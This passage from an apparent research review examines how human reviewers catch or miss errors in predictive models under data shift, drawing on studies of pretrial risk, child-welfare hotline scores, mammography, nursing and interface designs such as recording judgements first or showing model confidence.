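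A pilot with 15 students gives some idea of why people override a model. The model treated a drug charge as a sign that a defendant would break the terms of release. One student thought drug offences were minor and therefore predicted the opposite. Another questioned why the model associated violent charges with compliance. Liu and colleagues think that people facing serious charges may be more careful, but participants found this explanation hard to work out.

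### Explanations before and after a shift

Half of the experiment concerned explanations. Every group that received help saw which features counted for or against a prediction. Some could also change a defendant's age or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. Liu and colleagues expected this to expose the model's weak points.

Interactive explanations did not make the human-AI team more accurate than fixed ones did, or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, whether or not the cases resembled the training data. Participants who used them took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for those who saw fixed explanations. In the two tasks about defendants, participants with interactive explanations rated the model's help as more useful, even though their decisions were no better.

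Bansal and colleagues also found no extra gain from explanations, which made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. This lowers both h and c in the formula. Suppose an explanation reduces h from 0.05 to 0.03 and c from 0.40 to 0.30. With a model that is right 90% of the time, review lowers accuracy by 0.5 points without the explanation and raises it by 0.3 points with it, so a trial before the shift would favour the explanation. Once the model's accuracy falls to 70%, review adds 6.9 points with the explanation and 8.5 without it.

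Some evidence on explanations is positive. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments in which the AI gave explanations tended to show larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an association to be tested, since those experiments may also differ in other ways. A team can also perform much better than a person alone while still accepting most of the model's errors.

### How people judge a model without seeing outcomes

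People do not consistently rely less on a model when cases differ from its training data. In *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), a study of reliance under covariate shift, people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, although it performed worse on them, according to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). Unawareness of the shift does not obviously explain this, because Liu and colleagues describe the experiment as a study of people who were aware of it.

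This seems to contradict the finding for young defendants, though it resembles the one for short biographies. In the biography task, more reliance mostly meant keeping right answers, so it is not harmful in itself. Whether extra reliance hurts depends on how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones, and a single figure for reliance combines the two.

Review is difficult partly because reviewers often have little idea how well the model is doing, since true outcomes arrive late or not at all. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) investigated how people decide whether to rely on a model in such conditions.

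Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. In each case they made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. In the main design, the first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. The last 10 measured how willing participants were to follow the model.

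In the first experiment, Lu and Yin gave participants no information about the model's accuracy and arranged for its predictions to match the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 cases. How often the model had agreed with participants' confident judgements significantly affected how much they relied on it later.

Trusting a model more when it agrees with one's confident judgements is reasonable if those judgements are right. But Lu and Yin deliberately included cases on which most people were confident and wrong, and people trusted a model more when it made the same mistakes.

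In the second experiment, participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on they relied mostly on that figure, and how often they had agreed with the model no longer made much difference.

The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. After a confident disagreement, people relied on the model less if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure of, but not if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about.

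Lu and Yin studied limited feedback, not distribution shift, but their results suggest two ways a shift could go unnoticed. Suppose thieves begin testing stolen cards with small subscription payments, which both the model and the investigators regard as harmless. The investigators would agree with the model on every such payment, so their trust in it would grow as it missed more fraud. Or suppose the bank tells investigators how accurate the model was last year. They may give that number more weight than their own growing disagreement with the model, which is more recent evidence.

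### Corrections that are too similar

Many models predict a quantity, such as sales or the length of a hospital stay, and the reviewer has to decide how much to adjust the prediction. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied these adjustments in *Warnings and Endorsements*. They expected people to adjust every prediction by about the same amount, even though cases unlike the training data need larger adjustments.

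Suppose a model's forecasts are 2 units too low for ordinary products and 10 units too low for unusual ones. A reviewer who sees only one type can learn the right correction for it. A reviewer who sees both and adds 6 units every time makes the ordinary forecasts 4 units too high and leaves the unusual ones 4 units too low.

This behaviour appeared in the first online experiment. Participants who received a mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who received only one type. People did much better when they received only unfamiliar cases, so the difficulty was in telling the two types apart.

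Live data usually include both cases that resemble the training data and cases that don't. Webb and colleagues observed that a new method of card fraud changes the risk only for payments that resemble it. An investigator who has grown suspicious of the model may start overriding it even where it still works well.

In the second experiment, some participants saw a warning when a case had feature values that were unusual compared with the training data. The warning reduced their distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. An "endorsement", shown on familiar cases instead, reduced it by 28%, and showing both messages reduced it by 49%. If the proportions from the first experiment applied here too, participants who saw both messages would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one type of case.

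A third experiment tested what DiSorbo and colleagues call "fringeliers", cases whose features lie only slightly outside the range of the training data. These are difficult for any system of labels because a tiny difference in a feature can decide whether a warning appears, but the messages still helped. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park et al., 2021) reports a similar benefit in health applications, where a confidence score based on shift detection helped participants disregard unreliable results.

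These warnings depend on a case looking unusual, so they suit covariate shift better than concept drift. If thieves switch to payments with ordinary features, a system that compares only those features with the training data would give no warning and might label the model's score reliable. Other changes to the reviewer's screen may help in such cases.

### Lay participants and artificial shifts

Most of this evidence comes from people with no training in the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

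Studies that use novices as reviewers probably understate how useful review can be. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, although the earlier meta-analysis had found no significant difference between types of participant. In the pretrial task, people working without AI were correct on about 61% of older defendants, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues accept that judges might do better with the same model, but point out that judges find such predictions hard, so experience may not help much.

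Professionals may also know why the data have changed. A nurse in April 2020 knew about COVID-19, and a fraud investigator may hear about a new scam from a colleague before it shows up in any data. The participants in these experiments, who judged 20 strangers in about ten minutes, had no such information, so the values of c and h from the experiments are poor estimates for a hospital or a bank. The formula applies to any reviewers, and trained staff have their own difficulties noticing wrong scores.

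The shifts were artificial too. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the cases and kept the one that most reduced the model's accuracy. They then drew five random samples and used the one with the largest gap. This was sensible for an experiment meant to reveal differences in human behaviour, but it makes the drop in the model's accuracy a poor guide to ordinary deployments.

The out-of-distribution cases in the study were also easy to define, since defendants were split at a certain age. Participants could see the defendant's age and the length of the biography. In practice, the boundary is seldom so clear, and reviewers may not be able to see the feature that distinguishes new cases from the training data.

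Outcomes were also balanced, so half the defendants in each age group had broken the rules. Fraud is far rarer, so we can't tell from a gain of a few points in a balanced test how many more frauds would be caught.

The participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment also judged every case that the model judged. In card review, investigators see only alerts, so c is zero for any fraud that scores too low to trigger one, however good the investigators are.

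## Do professional reviewers notice when a score is wrong?

Professional reviewers sometimes correct for a wrong score and sometimes follow it, and training alone doesn't determine which they do. Call workers at a US child-welfare hotline often reached sensible decisions despite a faulty score. Radiologists and nursing students did far worse when a computer's advice was wrong than when it was right.

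Much of this research concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Because of this bias, a reviewer may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act on a false flag despite evidence against it. Psychologists also describe the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore a model's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes.

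### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Two models score each child from 1 to 20. One estimates the risk that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the risk that someone will report the child again. Workers see the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

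Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been returning zeros in place of some true values, so the calculation could miss a family's earlier contact with the authorities. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. For each of 11,802 reports, they compared the score the worker saw with the score the same model gave after they recalculated its inputs. They left out reports the county had to investigate by law and those tied to an open investigation, because workers had no choice in these cases.

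Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The workers did not follow the wrong ones blindly:

- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise.
- They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label by mistake.
- When a report should have had the label, they investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

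The reviewers had not simply ignored the tool either. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but its choice of reports changed. Among reports whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The social workers who visited the families reached similar conclusions. Among the families they visited whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. Nobody has the same information about families whose reports the call workers dropped.

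The call workers had evidence that the fault did not affect. They heard the caller's account, which was not an input to the model, and they could look up the family's records, which still held the correct values. Most of them had also done the job before the tool arrived, so they had learned to decide without a score.

The workers' judgement made up for part of the error, but the study doesn't show that they noticed it. Suppose two reports both display a score of 12, but the second should have had an 18. A worker who gives equal weight to the score and to the call and records will still find the second report more worrying, even without noticing that its score is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the values it was using.

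The fault also differs from most distribution shifts. De-Arteaga and colleagues could treat the recalculated score as correct because only the model's inputs were wrong. The fault resembles the missing and late inputs that Kopanitsa linked to declining calibration in hospitals. Under concept drift, the records would be accurate but would no longer predict the same outcomes, and an experienced worker might make the same mistake as the model.

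### Radiologists and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings on breast images that helps doctors choose the next step in care. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

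The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes come from a press release by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column applies the team accuracy formula to a system that is right on 28 of 40 cases, as in the second set.

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Implied overall accuracy |
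|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The system's suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the less experienced groups would have done better to accept every one. The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were about as accurate as the system. At these rates, a fall in the system's accuracy from 90% to 70% would lower the very experienced group's accuracy by about 7 points and the inexperienced group's by about 12.

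These figures compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with others that had incorrect ones, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to practice, since the system was simulated.

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 tested how a commercial AI tool's real errors affected people reading mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen had ten readers interpret 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the tool. This is better evidence of harm than the 2023 figures because each reader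 judged the same images with and without the tool, but ten readers and 14 cancers make a small sample.

Chen's team also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the tool had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, slightly fewer than the 0.47 they made when reading alone. AuntMinnie reports that these fixations were also shorter, but *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that seems to describe the same experiment, attributes the shorter fixations to the tool's false alarms. Such small differences are weak evidence that readers searched less carefully.

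Subtle errors also mislead specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues moved 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. When six breast radiologists saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment, they followed the altered recommendations in 36% of cases. The rate was 42% for the two least experienced readers and 30% for the two most experienced. Two readers per level are too few for a firm estimate of the effect of experience, but Dratsch and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a much larger group.

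One result suggests that very experienced readers can resist bad advice completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated "unremarkable" fell from 19 to 7 out of 30. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This result covers only false alarms, which may be easier to resist than misses.

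### Nurses and misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for other patients. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes that drew attention to relevant data, or with both.

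Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are changes in a measure based on the concern ratings, not in error rates. They also describe only the best and worst predictions, and performance in ordinary work would fall somewhere in between.

Participants and the algorithm had different strengths. Participants working alone easily judged some cases that the algorithm got badly wrong, but when they saw a misleading prediction, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Morey and colleagues' further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. An organisation therefore can't assume that staff who judge cases well when tested without the model will judge them equally well when shown a wrong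 score.

The notes made little difference, even though in some conditions they pointed to data that did not support the prediction. Participants could also see each patient's vital signs and laboratory results throughout. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

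Morey and colleagues write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Their own experiment provides little evidence on this, because only 12 participants were licensed nurses. The mammography results are better evidence, and they suggest that experience helps to some extent, at least in a task that specialists perform every day.

### Misses and false alarms

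Reviewers catch some errors better than others. In the July 2026 study, the commercial tool's misses did much more harm than its false alarms. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers were right 21% of the time alone and 39% with the tool. This improvement may be partly because some of the marks were weak. On one healthy mammogram, the tool displayed suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers had called for further tests when reading alone, but only two did after seeing those scores.

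Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) report in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar pattern among judges in Maryland, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations with clerical errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

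The call workers in Allegheny County showed the opposite pattern. They compensated well for scores that were too low, but clearly compensated for scores that were too high only at the top of the scale. The difference may come from how reviewers get the evidence. A call worker hears the worrying details of a call even if the score is low, whereas a mammogram reader has to find a small tumour and may stop looking sooner if there is no mark.

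A distribution shift can increase misses or false alarms. As Haque and colleagues' malware detectors aged, they missed more malware and raised fewer false alarms. If a fraud model ages the same way, most of its new errors will be misses, the kind of error that mammogram readers found hardest to catch.

### Rare targets and forgotten base rates

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar effect among newly trained airport screeners. Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many such misses are slips by people who have got used to answering "no" quickly. Their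 participants missed few rare targets when they could correct their last answer.

Experiments with professionals seldom reproduce this difficulty. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave breast radiologists one cancer for every healthy case to study how a high prevalence affects them. Many other tests use a similar mix for convenience. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment were malignant, as were 40 of the 60 in the study by Chen's team. Readers who expect a cancer in every second image are likely to search harder than those in ordinary screening, so these experiments may understate how many cancers reviewers miss in practice.

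The effect of a distribution shift on reviewers depends on whether it makes fraud more or less common in their queue. If fraud doubles and the model still flags the same share of it, investigators see more fraud and may miss less of it. But suppose fraudsters learn to get low scores, so that the 1,000 daily alerts in the card example contain 80 frauds instead of 160. An investigator who checks 100 alerts a day would then find at most 8 frauds on average, down from 16, and might become quicker to dismiss an alert. A new kind of fraud is also rare when it first appears, even if fraud as a whole is common.

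*Base-rate neglect* is a separate problem in how people interpret warnings. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, because the healthy group is so large that its false alarms far outnumber the true ones. People, including physicians, often say 80% instead.

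Someone who ignores the base rate will also fail to adjust when it changes. With the same test, the chance that a positive result means cancer rises to about 14% if 2% of the women have cancer, and drops to about 4% if 0.5% do. A reviewer who always puts this chance at 80% is therefore further from the truth when the disease becomes rarer. A static model also overestimates risk after such a change, so the reviewer and the model are wrong in the same direction.

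Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 lay participants to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first on their own and then with a model's advice. One version of the model was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if a developer used data from an outbreak and a clinic used the model afterwards. The version trained on too many dengue cases made participants worse at judging when to rely on the advice and reinforced their neglect of base rates. With the balanced version, participants' reliance on the model became more appropriate over time. Doctors know more about which diseases are going around, so the effect on them may be smaller.

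### Fatigue and long reliability

Reviewers' accuracy can change within a single morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, which means about 11 more false alarms per 100 healthy women. In a much simpler task, labelling small pictures of animals and vehicles, Mou and colleagues found nine people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the official attention checks. They picked these nine to show that such declines occur, so the figure is not an average. They propose a system that sends fewer cases to a person whose accuracy is falling.

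A shift makes fatigue worse if it adds alerts, as happened with the sepsis model in spring 2020. Reviewers also take longer on cases with more marks. In the July 2026 mammography study, median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. But a shift that makes a model miss more cases can shorten the queue. Reviewers would then be less tired and might judge the remaining alerts more accurately, but fewer of the true cases would reach them.

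Challen and colleagues write that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. They call this *automation complacency* and connect it to distribution shift. When a usually reliable model is applied to an unfamiliar kind of patient, it may report a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy clinician may then stop considering other diagnoses.

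Dratsch and colleagues built some of this trust by making the first ten suggestions in their experiment correct. They had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so it is unknown how much those ten suggestions contributed. In a workplace, reviewers may receive good advice for years before it goes wrong.

Gradual decline is probably the hardest case for reviewers, because they still trust the model because of its earlier record. A sudden, obvious failure can make them trust it less. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Relying less on the model helps if it has become unreliable everywhere, but not if it still works well on most cases.

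### Loss of practice

Reviewers who rely on a model for years may get worse at working without it, or may never learn to. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, tested the second possibility with logic puzzles that were new to all the participants. One group had a model's help for the first half of the puzzles and then lost it without warning, and another worked alone throughout. Both groups received constant feedback. The participants who started with help learned less about solving the puzzles, which became apparent only when the help stopped. Their performance fell further if they had trusted the model more blindly.

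The best-known evidence that established professionals can lose skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. They looked only at examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

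Critics replied that an observational study can't establish the cause. The centres performed many more colonoscopies after they introduced the tool, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may instead have come to expect the tool's prompts and searched less actively without them. They might recover a habit faster than a skill, but patients would be equally affected in the meantime.

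This possibility matters when hospitals judge such tools. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of human factors in this field, argues that detecting more lesions is not enough to make a system a success if it also makes clinicians less vigilant when they work without it.

Lost practice is more harmful when the data change. Bauer and colleagues point out that after concept drift, an organisation needs knowledgeable employees to make decisions themselves until it has enough new data to retrain the model. But by then the model has worked well for a long time, and employees have had little reason to practise. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after 2016, who had never made decisions without a score, would have coped as well with the fault. The puzzle experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would have.

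### What separates the successes from the failures

The call workers coped better with wrong scores than the radiologists did, even though they had to forecast what would happen to a child, while the radiologists were looking for an answer that was in principle visible in the image. One likely reason is that the call workers had independent information, because the caller's account reached them without passing through the model. The nursing students also had plenty of information, but it was not enough to protect them from a misleading prediction. It consisted of vital signs and test results, the kind of data from which such predictions are made, and it appeared next to a prominent summary of what the data supposedly meant.

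An error is also easier to correct if it is obviously absurd. In Allegheny County, a family with a long file could receive a very low score, and the worker could see the mismatch by opening the file. Pesapane and colleagues chose errors of one category because these would look plausible, and radiologists accepted about a third of them. Distribution shift can produce both absurd and plausible errors. A broken data feed may give a dying patient a low score, which a nurse at the bedside would probably question. If a fraudster imitates ordinary shopping, the investigator sees nothing odd.

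*Time* matters because reviewers need it to consult independent information. De-Arteaga and colleagues list the time to inspect the records among the probable reasons for the call workers' success, while the mammogram readers typically spent about half a minute on a case. But none of these studies gave some reviewers more time than others, so the separate effect of time is uncertain. The call workers also made decisions about real families, whereas the radiologists and nursing students knew that no patient depended on their answers.

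The evidence is weakest for feedback, which should help reviewers learn where a model fails. Participants in Bauer and colleagues' experiment received feedback throughout and still learned less when a model helped them. Feedback also tends to be one-sided. A fraud investigator who calls a cardholder about an alert gets information independent of the model and learns within minutes whether the alert was false, but makes no such call about payments the model let through.

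## Which changes to the reviewer's task help catch errors?

Reviewers accept fewer wrong recommendations if they record their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation. They also accept fewer right ones, so this helps mainly when the model is weak. Showing reviewers the model's confidence can help them accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, but only while that confidence is accurate. Researchers have mostly tested these changes to the task with models that behaved the same way throughout, so their value after a shift in the data is partly inferred.

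### The price of an extra correction

Suppose a new procedure raises *c*, the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct, by Δc, and *h*, the share of its right answers that they spoil, by Δh. If the model's own accuracy is *a*, the team's accuracy changes by

(1 − a)Δc − aΔh

A review procedure improves accuracy only if it raises c, the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct, by more than a / (1 − a) times as much as it raises h, the share of the model's correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. Here a is the model's accuracy, so the ratio is 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time and about 2.3 for one that is right 70% of the time. A procedure that raises c from 40% to 50% and h from 5% to 7% would lower accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with the better model and raise it by 1.6 points with the worse one. A bank that tried this procedure while its model was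 good would probably drop it, and so would not have it in place when a shift in the data made the model worse.

### Recording a judgement first

Public agencies often show officials the score at the start and ask them only to confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, which estimates whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The high-risk label may still be reasonable if other inmates reoffend much less, but officials who never state their own view have little occasion to consider whether it is.

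Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain judge defendants in three criminal cases from witness testimony. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgement. Part of this timing effect follows from the design, since advice can't affect a judgement already recorded. The third case also resembles the sudden failure of a reliable model, though two correct assessments are little evidence of reliability.

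In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers together with the image, while the other saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed a diagnosis when its answer differed from theirs. They also found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers at once gained slightly from agreeing with it more, although its errors cancelled much of the benefit. With a weaker AI, the group that answered first might do better. The order mattered little for critical or life-threatening findings.

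Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in the time the two groups took. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial of doctors' diagnoses, suggests that cases take modestly longer when the AI's opinion comes second. Cases took 631 seconds on average when doctors saw the AI's opinion first and 688 when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the second figure rose to 723 seconds, about 15% more than the first. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion second did use it, and their scores for practical decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

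None of these studies compared the two orders before and after a shift in the data. An organisation that records reviewers' first judgements can also use them as blind labels for retraining.

### Hiding the model's answer

Some systems pass a case to a person only when the model is unsure. The system can then show the reviewer the model's tentative answer, or only a note that the model has deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared these options with 198 online participants, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The model would defer on all 80 photographs, and it was wrong on half of them.

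Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model and 61.9% with only the note. On average, showing the model's answer lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Showing the answer alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

The losses were larger because the photographs that the model got wrong were also harder for people. Without the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. They were therefore guessing on the second group, so a wrong answer from the model could easily sway them.

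If those two effects stayed the same, showing the model's answer would help only where the model was right on more than 63% of deferred cases (8.7 / 13.8). Hiding it should become more useful if a shift makes the model worse on these cases. But Bondi and colleagues did not test a shift, and they doubt that their exact results would carry over to other data or tasks. They suspect the note made people concentrate harder, which may have taken extra time, but they did not measure this. Hiding the answer also doesn't help catch confident errors, because a system that defers only uncertain cases never sends those to a reviewer.

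### Showing the model's confidence

In principle, a reviewer who sees the model's confidence can accept its high-confidence answers and check the low-confidence ones. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) with 272 people who guessed whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right on 32 of the 40 cases. Its confidence was low on four of its eight errors and high on the other four.

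People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only its answer, 78.0% for people working alone and 80% for the model. The team therefore did better than either the person or the model. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who also saw the confidence had:

- about twice the odds of accepting a right answer
- about 0.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer with low confidence
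- about 2.8 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer with high confidence

The overall gain thus depended on the share of errors that came with a warning, which Behzad and colleagues had set at half. That share may be much smaller after a shift in the data. For example, a fraud model may classify a new kind of fraud as legitimate with almost complete confidence, and showing a reviewer that confidence would make them more likely to agree.

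Another group in the experiment saw how often the model had been right about similar people. They resisted low-confidence errors about as well as the other group and accepted somewhat fewer high-confidence errors, though the difference between the two groups was not significant. The accuracy rate they saw also comes from old cases, so it can become wrong when the data change.

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) comes closest to a test under data shift. Its 135 participants identified objects in distorted photographs, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. The best classifier had trained extensively on distorted images, the middle one briefly, and the worst one not at all, so the distorted photographs were unlike the worst classifier's training data.

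Showing people the classifier's confidence raised their odds of a right final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best and 64% with the worst. People who saw the worst classifier's confidence also changed their answers more often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect poor calibration, which was worst in that classifier, but they could not separate its effect from that of low accuracy. Even with confidence shown, advice from every classifier improved people's average accuracy.

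There is little evidence from clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two studies that tested such displays. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

An organisation should check the model's confidence against recent outcomes before showing it to reviewers. This is hard for a new kind of case, because the outcomes may not be known yet. Warnings that a case is unfamiliar partly avoid this problem, because they don't rely on the model's confidence. General reminders that AI makes mistakes are a weak substitute. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that such reminders helped people avoid picking up an AI's bias. But in one experiment, on cases where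 the AI's advice was wrong, the error rate was 32% with a reminder, 35% without one and 4% among people who had no AI.

### Explanations of a biased model

Explanations might be more useful than a confidence figure after the data shift, because they could show that a model relies on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of patients' breathing failure. Half of them saw heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

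Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmaps and 4.4 with them. Deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs.

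The biased models resemble those that distribution shift could plausibly produce, although the study did not test shift. A model may learn that age predicts pneumonia at one hospital and then be used at another where the link is weaker. Clinicians would have to recognise that the highlighted area was a sign of age and that the model was using it improperly. Jabbour says they must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

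Even with a good model, explanations can add little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and explanations, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Explanations can also take time, as Liu and colleagues' interactive ones did.

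### Planted test cases

In airport security, software known as *threat image projection* inserts stored pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether they caught the fake threat. Screeners see targets more often and get regular feedback on misses, which ordinary work rarely provides.

Practice and feedback may help people find rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep looking for rare ones afterwards. The sessions mainly made people more willing to report a target, so they are also likely to increase false alarms.

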